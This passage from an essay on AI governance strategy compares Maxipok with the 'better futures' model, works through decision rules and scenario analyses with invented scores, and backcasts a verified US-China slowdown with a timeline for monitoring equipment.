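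The evidence for such a gap is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but twice is far less than a thousand times. There is also some evidence against a gap. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. People also say they wouldn't risk a good life for a small chance of the best possible one, though they may just be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right because all this evidence comes from human brains and the question is about whatever minds may exist in the distant future.

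#### Divided resources and lasting effects

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of the universe. Some would make valorium and others wouldn't, so the total value could be anywhere between the extremes. Slightly increasing the share of the universe controlled by groups with good values would then make the future better, even if it didn't prevent a catastrophe.

A commenter pointed out that this depends on the number of groups. Suppose each group has an independent 50% chance of using its equal share well. With two groups, the standard deviation of the total share used well is about 35 percentage points. With 10,000 groups, it is half a point, so nearly every surviving future would be about equally good and survival would again be what mattered. The calculation assumes that nothing affects all the groups at once. A founding law on the rights of digital minds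 might affect every group, and so could change the total share used well even if there were many groups.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or spread smoothly should still expect a good many in between. A defender could reply that the stakes are far higher if valorium exists, so people should act as though it does. MacAskill and Assadi answer that, by the same reasoning, a less likely theory with even higher stakes would outweigh that one, and so on without end.

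Maxipok can also be defended on the grounds that nothing short of catastrophe will make a difference in the long run. Empires, wars and moral fashions fade, and in a million years it may not matter who wrote the first treaty on AI. But even if only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, Maxipok isn't the right rule. People should instead try to preserve any civilisation that descends from humanity, which could include one run by AI systems that replaced humans.

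MacAskill and Assadi think that some non-catastrophic effects could last anyway, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking each copy against the original. Groups that settled other star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, because the distances are so great. Even a brief advantage could matter, since a dictator who secures ten years in power could use them to secure twenty more, and AI might arrive within that time and make the regime permanent.

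#### What the commenters said

The most useful objection came from a commenter who thought that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger principle than Bostrom's. Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. The critics would therefore have to show that people would do better by following a different rule, not just that Maxipok fails in some cases.

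The same commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them.

MacAskill and Assadi's alternative to Maxipok is harder to use. In the plain-language summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they ask altruists to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Few people could tell whether a decision about asteroid mining would pass that test. But Maxipok isn't easy to apply either. A reader of the newsletter objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing ahead would reduce existential risk, and that the rest of the debate is meaningless until people know.

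Maxipok is a poor rule of thumb for choosing between target states, though the commenter is right about rules of thumb in general. Many candidate states differ mainly in who would hold power and what would become permanent. A strategist who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would ignore those differences unless they were enormous. Maxipok works better for ruling out states that leave the risk of catastrophe high.

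### The survival-and-flourishing model

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. *S* (surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F* (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives the model from the full sum. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what someone expects. It counts a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and such futures add so little to the total that they can be left out of the sum. The paper also assumes that if humanity survives this century, nobody today can affect whether it survives later ones, which leaves only the two factors.

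MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be. He claims that raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would then do as much good as removing all the risk. The arithmetic is right:

- at the start, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.08;
- with no risk, it is worth 1 × 0.10, or 0.10;
- with the risk unchanged and *F* at 12.5%, it is worth 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.10.

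Removing all the risk multiplies the value of the future by 1/*S*, so increasing *F* by the same factor does as much good. That factor is 1.25 at 80% survival and would be 2 at 50%.

He also compares solving each problem completely. Removing all the risk gains 0.02, while raising *F* to 100% gains 0.72, or 36 times as much. The general ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)], which is very sensitive to the inputs. Forethought considers values of *S* from 65% to 99% and of *F* from 50% down to 1%, which give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801. Someone who thought that AI was more dangerous and good futures were easier to reach might put survival at 50% and flourishing at 70%. The ratio would then be about 0.43, and survival would be the bigger problem. The figure of 36 therefore comes mostly from the belief that a future in which humanity survives will probably waste 90% of its potential.

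#### Worlds that need saving

The simple model also treats the two factors as independent, though they probably aren't. MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with the point that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is likely to be badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of its potential, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average potential achieved is 10%.

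But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. Removing all the risk in both worlds would therefore gain 0.0038, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the simple version.

The correlation could also run the other way. If AI turns out to need much less computing power than people expect, it will become dangerous sooner, but a given amount of computing power will also be able to produce more of whatever is valuable. Forethought considers this effect weaker, but says this is debatable.

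Strategists should estimate survival and flourishing separately for each target state. In the earlier imaginary example, a council of AI systems removed nearly all risk but nobody could change its rules, while eight free rival powers faced a 39% risk over a century. Over that century, the rivals' world is worth more only if its future, if it survives, would be at least 1.65 times as good as the council's. If the risk continued at the same rate for two centuries, that future would have to be about 2.7 times as good.

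#### From scale to priorities

The value of working on a problem depends on how neglected it is as well as how large it is. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. People already have strong reasons to want to survive, while few care as much about whether distant galaxies are used wisely. By the American government's usual valuation of a life, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

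That lack of interest also makes the work harder. One country or company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research alone, but rules for space or for digital minds usually require many governments to agree. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two considerations roughly cancel out.

Taken literally, the estimates would still put flourishing far ahead of survival, because Forethought puts its scale at about 100 times that of survival. But Forethought concludes only that the two are in the same "ballpark", which is sensible because the figures for neglectedness and tractability are guesses. Forethought also notes that work in these neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because the work takes time to produce results. Anyone who expects AI research to be automated in 2027 should therefore give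 more weight to survival, or to the few questions about flourishing that somebody will settle very soon.

MacAskill doesn't claim that people should always maximise this total. Special obligations to people alive today, for example, generally favour survival.

### Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet

At least one group tried to put numbers into something like the full sum. By 2022, a team at Open Philanthropy led by Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith had built a rough spreadsheet that modelled several steps at once:

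1. the chance that each country would gain a "decisive lead" in AI if nobody intervened;
2. how much various interventions would change those chances;
3. the probability of different outcomes if a particular country had the lead.

This matches the formula for gain fairly closely. The interventions give Δ*p*, and the outcomes give the values of the state and of whatever it displaces.

Karnofsky himself called the model hard to follow and "probably brittle", because small choices about how to build it might make a big difference. He thought people would be right to mock it if anyone used it in that form for high-stakes decisions.

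Such a model would be brittle because the gain depends on the difference between two values, and that difference may be smaller than the error in either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 0.45 if one country leads and 0.40 if its rival does, and that each estimate could be wrong by 0.1. The true difference could be anything from −0.15 to +0.25, so a funder who spent a billion dollars because of the estimated 0.05 difference could make the world worse.

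The team used the spreadsheet more modestly, trying many combinations of assumptions to find which conclusions changed little and which assumptions both changed the answer a lot and seemed possible to investigate. Even a poor estimate can be useful in this way. If the answer reverses whenever someone changes the assumed difficulty of alignment, research into how difficult alignment is would probably be worth more than further refining the total.

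### Criteria that stand in for the full sum

When people can't calculate the sum, they can ask simpler questions that bear on its parts:

| Criterion | What to ask | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | How much could the available effort raise the state's chances in time? | The change in probability |
| Stability | Would the state last long enough to do its job? | The outcomes it leads to |
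| Reversibility | Could people leave it if it went badly? | The risk of being stuck in a bad outcome |
| Spread of power | Could one person, company, government or AI decide for everyone? | The risk of tyranny or of locking in poor values |
| Legitimacy | Would the people it affects have good reason to accept how it came about? | Stability, and possibly the value of the outcome itself |
| Cooperation-compatibility | Could its supporters announce it without provoking rivals? | The change in probability, and what the state displaces |

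The gain from aiming for a state is a product, so a state that no one can reach in time is useless as a target, however fair and stable it would be. Scoring each state out of ten on every criterion and adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake. It would also count some benefits twice, because the criteria overlap. For example, a widely accepted treaty may be more stable because people accept it, so its scores for legitimacy and stability would partly reflect the same benefit.

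MacAskill's reasons for spreading power in a viatopia also apply to other target states. So does the worry that each additional actor might cause a disaster. MacAskill and Assadi want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern AGI. How much spreading power helps depends on which powers people share.

Legitimacy fits the formula least well. MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good result. If only the result counts, a free vote and a coup that produce the same institutions have the same value. People who find that unacceptable can count how an outcome came about as part of its value, or rule out some routes entirely. Even someone who cares only about results has reason to prefer the vote, since people who never accepted an arrangement are more likely to try to overturn it.

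The term cooperation-compatible comes from Karnofsky, who wanted a vision of the AI transition that people could promote in public. The parties would be fairly likely to cooperate if each expected the others to follow it. His example of a plan that fails this test is that of someone who intends to set up a global government by force and trusts only their own judgement to run it well.

The reaction to a plan can cancel its benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a national lead is worth 0.6 and the alternative is worth 0.4. If a push for the lead shifts 10 percentage points of probability to it from the alternative, the gain is 0.02. If announcing the push also shifts 7 points from the alternative to a ruinous war worth 0.1, the loss is 0.021, and the plan does slight harm overall. Keeping the plan secret might avoid the reaction for a while, but rivals who discovered it would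 have less reason to believe any later promise.

Maxipok does well by this standard. One commenter thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to lock in. Governments might still agree to postpone those choices. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, which each country could support while hoping for a different settlement later.

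### When stability and reversibility conflict

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would be very stable, which is a large part of what is wrong with it. People who might be mistaken about having reached a good state want to be able to leave it, even though they would want it to last if they were sure.

A small model shows how confident they would have to be. Suppose people have a probability *q* of having chosen a good arrangement. If they make it permanent, they keep whatever they have. If they leave it open to change, there is a probability *e* that they will escape from a bad arrangement into a good one, and a probability *l* that they will lose a good arrangement and end up with a bad one. Leaving it open is better when:

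(1 − *q*) × *e* > *q* × *l*

If a bad arrangement had a 60% chance of improving and a good one had a 20% chance of collapsing (both figures are invented), making the arrangement permanent would be better only if people were more than 75% sure they had chosen well. If the two chances were equal, the threshold would be 50%. The difference in value between good and bad arrangements cancels out of the calculation, so higher stakes alone are not a reason to make an arrangement permanent.

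The people choosing are also likely to overestimate *q*, because the founders of nearly every regime have thought their own regime was good. They partly control the two probabilities, since they can make an arrangement hard to change without making it permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest that important treaties should lapse unless countries reauthorise them. For a treaty on AI, that would give members a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it would also set a date on which a government could lawfully leave and start racing. Members could reduce that danger by voting well before the expiry date and keeping inspectors in place for some years afterwards, so that they could still monitor any country that left to race.

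## Choosing when the future is uncertain and people disagree

What a target state is worth often depends on facts that nobody knows yet, and the people choosing it may disagree about those facts. Suppose there are three possible targets. A is a long halt, B is a race to put one country ahead, and C is a slowdown that two rivals supervise together. The table gives each target invented scores out of 100, which depend on how hard alignment turns out to be:

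| Target | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 10 |
| C | 74 | 34 |

B is the best target if alignment is easy, and A is best if it is hard. C is second best either way, but it can still be the right choice.

### Three decision rules

One way to choose is by expected value, which weights each score by its probability. If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, A is worth 60 − 10*p*, B is worth 80 − 70*p* and C is worth 74 − 40*p*. B is the best choice when *p* is below 0.2, C from 0.2 to about 0.47, and A above that.

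Expected value uses whatever people know about the odds, and someone who makes many separate decisions this way will usually do better overall than someone who ignores the odds. But humanity will go through the AI transition only once, so good results on average may be little comfort. Defenders of the rule reply that, if the scores already reflect how much people dislike risk, the rule also follows from a few consistency conditions that apply to a single choice as much as to many. A more practical difficulty is that someone has to estimate *p*. If one expert says 0.1 and another says 0.6, their estimates lead to different targets, and C would be best for much of the range between them.

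People who don't trust any estimate of *p* can compare the worst cases instead. The worst score is 50 for A, 34 for C and 10 for B, so this rule picks A. It makes most sense when the worst case is permanent. But it would still pick A if the chance of hard alignment were one in a million, and so give up 20 points in nearly every case. It also can't separate the targets if every one of them could end in extinction, because then all the worst scores are the same.

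A third rule compares regrets. The regret of a target is the gap between its score and the best score that any target would have achieved in the same circumstances:

| Target | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 16 | 16 |

C's largest regret is the smallest of the options, so this rule picks C. Groups may like the rule because, whatever the truth turns out to be, nobody can complain that a much better option was available. But it has an odd flaw, which is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the others it picks. Suppose someone proposes D, a halt lasting a century, which scores 30 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard. D's largest regret would be 50, so the rule would reject it. But D raises the best possible score in the hard case to 60, which raises C's largest regret to 26 while A's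 stays at 20, so the rule now picks A. A campaigner could exploit this by adding proposals that nobody intends to adopt.

Expected value is probably the best place to start when choosing a target state, because it uses what evidence people have about how hard alignment is. The regrets are a useful check when the estimate of *p* is uncertain. Someone who puts *p* at 0.19 should narrowly prefer B, but would lose almost nothing by choosing C and would be much safer if the estimate were too low.

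### When people give different odds

Suppose three officials accept all the scores but put the chance of hard alignment at 10%, 30% and 60%. Going by expected value, the first would choose B, the second C and the third A. If they settle on C, the first official gives up 3 points by their own estimate and the third gives up 4. The third would give up 16 points if they settled on B, and the first would give up 14 if they settled on A. C would also win a head-to-head vote against either A or B.

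C works as a compromise because it does fairly well in both cases, but not every compromise does. A treaty that bound only careful companies might be worse than either a full halt or no halt.

The officials could also try to find out who is right. At the middle estimate of 30%, C has an expected score of 62. If they knew the answer before choosing, they would take B in the easy case and A in the hard one, for an expected score of 71. Research that settled the question would therefore raise the expected score by up to 9 points, but only if all three believed the result and it arrived before they committed to an option.

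Disagreements about values are harder to resolve this way. One official may give B a score of 80 in the easy case and another only 40. No discovery about alignment would narrow that gap if the second official scored B lower because they can't accept one country dominating the rest, even if everyone is safe and rich.

### Scenarios in place of forecasts

Convergence Analysis thinks forecasts about AI are too unreliable for choosing a strategy. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts, the answers varied with the wording of the questions. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters and experts debated existential risks for months without coming closer to agreement on AI. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning, which means testing each strategy against several plausible futures. It presents this as a complement to forecasting, because a strategy will usually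 work in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone must then judge which scenarios are more likely.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as variables are added. Three possible dates for AGI and three levels of alignment difficulty give nine combinations. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would still work as AI developed, had 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one variable at a time, which can miss important interactions. For example, a person might want AGI to come later if alignment is hard and sooner if it is easy, so asking only about dates would not produce a useful answer.

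Kilian and colleagues started with 14 variables, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. They reduced these combinations to four scenarios by asking experts how each variable was likely to turn out. As Convergence Analysis points out, the scenarios are therefore only as good as the experts' forecasts, although scenarios were supposed to avoid relying on forecasts.

### Three strategies by timeline and alignment difficulty

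The group has also used a grid of timelines and alignment difficulty to compare three strategies. In "cooperative development", laws and international agreements favour trustworthy developers, whose AI systems then help to defend everyone else. In "strategic advantage", the United States or an alliance takes charge of its laboratories and gets ahead. A "global moratorium" stops work above some level of capability. Roughly, the preferred strategies are:

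| Alignment | Transformative AI within 5 years | In 5 to 20 years | In more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger safeguards, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

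The one exception is when transformative AI is about three years away or less. A moratorium then becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because society would have little time to prepare for misuse and careless developers.

The researchers based the grid on their own reasoning, without data on how such strategies perform. They assumed that a person starts out indifferent between the three strategies, and that governments could carry out any of them. They judged cooperative development the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest, but left this out of the grid. The grid therefore shows which strategy would be best if governments adopted it, which may not be the best one to work towards.

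The researchers rank several aims to decide what counts as a good result. The first is to prevent extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing. The second is to avoid getting stuck in a world that is tolerable but far below its potential, such as an authoritarian surveillance state where most people's lives are still worth living. The lower aims are to avoid any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values, and to leave room for moral progress. People with different politics could accept most of this list. But applying the order strictly would lead to the same problem as Maxipok, because even the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction would justify authoritarian rule.

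The grid also shows that two people who agree completely about alignment could want opposite policies because they disagree about dates. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view that AI research will probably be automated in 2027 would use the left-hand column, and someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's medians would use the right-hand one.

If alignment is easy, the preferred strategy changes from cooperation to racing and then to halting as transformative AI gets closer. A government would race if it expected transformative AI in four years but halt if it expected it in two. Nobody can forecast the date that precisely, so a government near the boundary between racing and halting would do better to look for measures useful under both strategies, such as protecting its laboratories from theft.

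### Strategies that people can leave

A mistaken choice matters less if people can change it. According to the same researchers, cooperative development is the easiest of the three to leave. Governments could move from there to a moratorium by tightening their rules in stages, or start a national project if cooperation failed. A country would find it much harder to leave a race, because by then it would have given its rivals good reasons not to trust it.

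A moratorium could lead back to cooperative development, but progress could then be very sudden if chips had kept improving during the moratorium. The researchers think it is infeasible to move from a moratorium to a race for strategic advantage, though if one major country left the moratorium to race, others would probably follow.

Being able to switch can be worth more than a small difference in scores. At a 30% chance of hard alignment, B has an expected score of 59 and C has 62. Suppose that if alignment proved hard, people who chose B might be able to switch to A and get its score of 50, but people who chose C couldn't switch. B would then be better if the chance of switching in time were above 25%. A country in the middle of a race would probably have a lower chance than that, because its leaders would have to recognise the danger, admit that the race was a mistake and persuade a rival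 to stop as well.

This is a good reason to begin with cooperative development where there is time for it. But people sometimes call a strategy flexible when they only mean that it hasn't committed them to anything yet. For example, a government that doesn't know where the chips are can't quickly tighten its rules into a moratorium.

### Nine visions and what separates them

Delaney and colleagues compare nine strategic visions, meaning high-level views of how to get through the AI transition. The visions differ in how much governments take part, how far AI development is concentrated in one place, and how countries with powerful AI relate to each other. They rate each vision red (bad), yellow (in between) or green (good) for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain power over everyone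 else.

The team calls these ratings subjective. Rating the dangers separately is sensible because readers can then apply their own priorities. Someone who fears war most and someone who fears tyranny most can agree on every colour and still prefer different visions. But a three-colour scale can hide large differences. A plan with a 5% chance of success and one with a 25% chance might both be red for feasibility, even though the second would be five times as promising if the two were equally valuable.

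The way the team connects beliefs to policies is perhaps more useful than the colours. A person's views on certain cruxes, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries, lead them to a vision, and they support the policies that fit it. People arguing about a policy can follow the same connections backwards to find the source of their disagreement.

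Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, spells out such cruxes by listing what each plan would need in order to work. A selection of his conditions follows:

| Plan | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Dominance by one country | A large lead or AI that is easy to control; technical secrets that spread slowly; a leader that eventually shares the benefits |
| Relinquishment, or a temporary halt | Clear triggers for stopping; few chances to develop AI in secret; a safe way to resume |
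| Immunization, or strong defences | Defences that improve faster than attacks; progress slow enough for society to adapt |
| Standardization under an international inspectorate | No uncooperative country far ahead; enforcement that still works if one country's AI suddenly improves |
| Coproduction, or a joint project | Progress that depends on very large investment; no uncooperative country far ahead; no member able to seize the project |

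Some of these conditions conflict. Dominance works only if other countries are slow to learn the leader's secrets, while immunization works better if AI spreads quickly so that everyone can use it for defence. A government that tried to prepare for both might do neither well. Other plans can be combined. As Parikh points out, a temporary halt could be an interim step towards international inspection, and a leading coalition could run a joint project.

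Other writers have divided the possibilities differently. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offer six archetypal strategies and finish with several "no-regret" steps. An earlier series of forum posts, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, covers 15 perspectives. There is no single correct number of options. This is a problem for anyone who wants to minimise the largest regret, since adding or removing an option can change which of the others ranks best.

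### Policies tested in five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tests individual policies instead of whole strategies. Its method starts with five scenarios, which CFG (2025) developed by consulting experts and by morphological analysis, a way of combining possible values of many variables and looking for combinations that fit together. In CFG's *The future of AI*, the two key variables are whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether a single actor dominates its development. The scenarios are:

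- Plateau, in which AI reaches technical limits and becomes a widespread, useful tool;
- Big AI, in which a few companies control the most capable systems;
- Arms Race, in which AI becomes central to the rivalry between the United States and China;
- Diplomacy, in which a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses;
- Takeoff, in which AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

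Each scenario has two endings, which can be very different. In one ending of Plateau, the leading company's largest training run disappoints, investors lose interest, and people enjoy cheap AI that improves slowly. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments. A policy that suits the first ending may be useless in the second.

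For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators began with more than 40 possible policies. They judged each policy's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and stated how confident they were in recommending it. Each evaluator also chose a top ten. CFG kept the 20 policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that evaluators recommended with high confidence and often placed in their top ten.

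It considers six of the 20 very urgent:

- unifying Europe's capital markets;
- hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay;
- creating special zones where companies can build data centres more quickly;
- using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks;
- researching how to make AI models harder to misuse;
- funding basic safety science.

A policy can do well in every scenario but be more valuable in some than in others. CFG considers unified capital markets critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where developers need huge sums, but less urgent in Plateau. It also rates the policy's political prospects as poor and gives it the highest difficulty rating. It may still be a good policy, but campaigners with a small budget might achieve more by backing a slightly less valuable one that is much easier to pass.

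A policy among the 20 can still do harm. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial when three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular scenario, but did not automatically remove it from the list. The policies also depend on one another. CFG warns governments against adopting only their favourites, because a joint European laboratory, for example, would need the computing power that the special zones are meant to provide. If a plan needed three policies and each had an independent 70% chance of passing (an invented figure), the plan would have only about a 34% chance. A policy that needs several others in place to work in all five futures is therefore less dependable than it looks.

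The evaluators' scores are again judgements, and the scenarios can go out of date. In Plateau, capabilities level off by late 2026, but METR's study found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. That makes Plateau less likely than it seemed in 2025, though progress could still slow later. A policy that made the list mainly because it would be valuable in Plateau is now worth reassessing. CFG says it will update the analysis as AI changes.

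### Aims that hold and aims that reverse

A policy can work well across many possible futures and still not suit people with different visions of what the future should be. CFG assumes that Europe should be competitive, secure and influential, and asks what would help it in different futures. Delaney and colleagues ask which policies would help people who are pursuing different visions. Building more data centres in Europe might easily pass CFG's test. But for someone who wants a worldwide halt, it would mean more chips for inspectors to track and more investors with a reason to oppose the halt.

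Better cybersecurity at AI companies helps almost every plan, so it passes the visions test. A larger American lead over China fails the test because it helps some plans but harms those that rely on a balance of power.

Not everyone accepts that the lead is so divisive. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include extending it among the measures they think the United States can safely take now. They wrote after AI company employees had called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, they looked for preparations that would meet five conditions:

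- apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They argue that a longer lead would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations. This is reasonable if the United States intends to use the time and does negotiate. But the main objection to the lead is how a rival would respond, which none of the five conditions covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer lead is worth 4 points if it ends in an agreement and −6 if it ends in a more dangerous race. It would then be worth having only if the chance of an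 agreement were above 60%. A policy whose value depends so much on a disputed probability isn't strictly low-regret, though it may still be a good bet.

Their case for developing verification technology is stronger. By measures they call optimistic, barely 50 people worldwide work on it, and none of the technology is mature. Better ways to check how others are using their chips would help with a halt, a supervised slowdown or a joint project, and might calm two rivals threatening each other with sabotage. If no agreement ever came, the money wasted would be small compared with what companies spend on AI.

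The same reasoning can be applied to other aims:

| Aim | Plans it would help | Where it would do little or cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Better cybersecurity at AI companies | Nearly all | Very strong security could weaken deterrence by sabotage |
| Verification technology | Halts, slowdowns, joint projects | A race in which neither side wants limits |
| More AI expertise in government | Nearly all | Governments whose leaders ignore the experts |
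| A larger American lead | National lead, possibly negotiation from strength | Plans that rely on a balance of power |
| Wide public access to the best AI | Many developers with strong defences | A halt, or a lead that depends on secrecy |

Aims that hold across most plans tend to be modest, and choosing only those can mean missing much larger benefits. Suppose five futures are equally likely. One policy adds 1 point in each, while another adds 10 points in four and subtracts 5 in the fifth. The second policy is worth 7 points on average, but accepting only policies with no downside would exclude it. Being that strict makes more sense when the damage would be permanent. When people could undo the damage, they should usually accept some risk of it for a much larger expected benefit.

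### Whether many robust goals exist

Muehlhauser doubted in 2021 that people working on AI governance knew of many intermediate goals that were clearly good. He noted that they might agree even less on the basic questions than they had a few years before, possibly because the number of experienced people, and so of opinions, had grown. Open Philanthropy did not require a consensus before spending large sums, but he thought the lack of one reflected real uncertainty about which goals would help. Agreement also seemed to him harder to reach in AI governance than in pandemic prevention.

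The commenter who had seen little serious work on the problem also said that good goals had not been hard to find. One such goal was for people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when they are needed. This goal led to specific policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when armed forces buy AI software. The commenter would be surprised if people who studied the goal disagreed with it.

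Muehlhauser replied that people did disagree, even about the goal of making governments better informed about AI. Some didn't think it was harmful but doubted it would make much difference. He also said there had been a fair amount of unpublished work on intermediate goals, which had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already share its conclusions. The commenter welcomed this but wanted more of the work made public, and added that being well informed isn't enough if officials have bad incentives or no room to act.

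Both are partly right. It is fairly easy to think of goals that almost nobody would oppose, but much harder to find ones that are also important enough to deserve most of a large budget. The commenter was right that private work is a poor way to settle this, because outsiders can't find its mistakes or build on it.

Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and credibility that they could use once someone knew what to do. He guessed that if a decisive period for AI came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last from 2 to 15 years. His advice was good for someone who expected to wait a decade or more, but it is much less useful if the decisive period has already begun, because a person still gaining experience in 2030 may have missed it.

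In late 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to gather opinions in the open by surveying people about 53 intermediate goals. The answers date from about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth copying, but high average support for a goal can hide a minority who think it is dangerous, and that minority matters a great deal to anyone looking for robust goals. The survey also asked for each person's theory of victory, so researchers using the same design could check whether a goal's supporters held many different theories or shared one.

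Parikh has raised the doubt again more recently. He thinks it is reasonable for people in policy to make small improvements when they can, but that this works much better if there are many good goals that don't conflict, and he isn't sure there are. He would like people to explain which overall plan their work is meant to serve. This would help even if they never agreed on a plan, because publishing their assumptions would make it easier to notice when two campaigns were undermining each other.

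People who disagree about the odds can sometimes do better than a compromise by agreeing to a conditional plan. In the example at the start, the official who puts the chance of hard alignment at 10% wants B, with an expected score of 73, and the one who puts it at 60% wants A, with an expected score of 54. If they agree to wait for a reliable test, then pursue B if alignment proves easy and A if it proves hard, the first official expects 77 points and the second expects 62. Both prefer this deal to getting their own way immediately, and each believes the test will probably come out in their favour. They would have to agree on the test beforehand, and neither could start the race while waiting for the result.

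## Turning the target into government and laboratory decisions

A government that has chosen a target state still has to decide what to fund this year, and a laboratory still has to decide which systems to train and release. Planners can connect the target to these decisions by backcasting, which means working back from the target to something they can do now. John Robinson, who studied energy policy, named the method in 1982. He thought governments relied too heavily on forecasts of energy demand and should also ask how to reach the futures they wanted.

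Karnofsky recommended a similar exercise for alignment research in *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to his 2022 list. A researcher would imagine a line of research going as well as possible, work back to the results that should appear along the way, and estimate the probability of each.

### Backcasting in four steps

1. State the target so that an observer could check whether it had arrived.
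2. List what must be true before it can arrive.
3. Order those conditions by how long they take, noting which ones have to wait for others.
4. Find the first decision that cannot wait.

A usable target has a date, a measurable condition and someone who can check whether the condition has been met. "A responsible slowdown" fails at step 1 because two governments could each claim to have achieved it while their companies carried on as before.

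At step 2, planners tend to list everything that would help. To find out which items are necessary, they can try to imagine reaching the target without each one. Strong public support, for example, would help an AI treaty but isn't strictly necessary, since governments have signed many treaties that few voters had heard of. A short list is a good sign, because each extra condition makes the plan more fragile.

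Step 3 gives each condition a latest start date, which is its deadline minus the total time needed for the tasks that must be done in sequence to meet it. At step 4, a decision may be urgent because the work it starts is slow or because someone is about to do something irreversible.

### A verified slowdown by the United States and China

One possible target is a slowdown that the two rivals supervise together, as in Plan A. A checkable version might require that, by the end of June 2029, no developer in either country is training a system above an agreed limit and inspectors from each side can confirm this at every large data centre. The date and all the durations below are invented, though allowing 18 months for the monitoring equipment fits Plan A's estimate of one or two years.

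| Condition | Months needed | Finish by the end of | Start by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment works on both countries' chips | 18 | June 2028 | December 2026 |
| Each side has trained inspectors | 10 | June 2028 | August 2027 |
| Both sides allow access to a few data centres for a trial | 6 | June 2028 | December 2027 |
| The trial succeeds | 6 | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| Each country has a legal register of large chip stocks | 18 | December 2028 | June 2027 |
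| Both sides agree on the limit and on how to respond to violations | 12 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| Inspections cover every large data centre | 6 | June 2029 | December 2028 |

The longest chain of steps runs from the equipment through the trial to full inspection and takes 30 months. The most urgent decision is therefore to pay engineers to build and test monitoring equipment. Negotiations over the limit, which would get far more attention, could start a year later. If the equipment took 24 months instead of 18, the slowdown would begin at the end of 2029, however quickly the diplomats worked.

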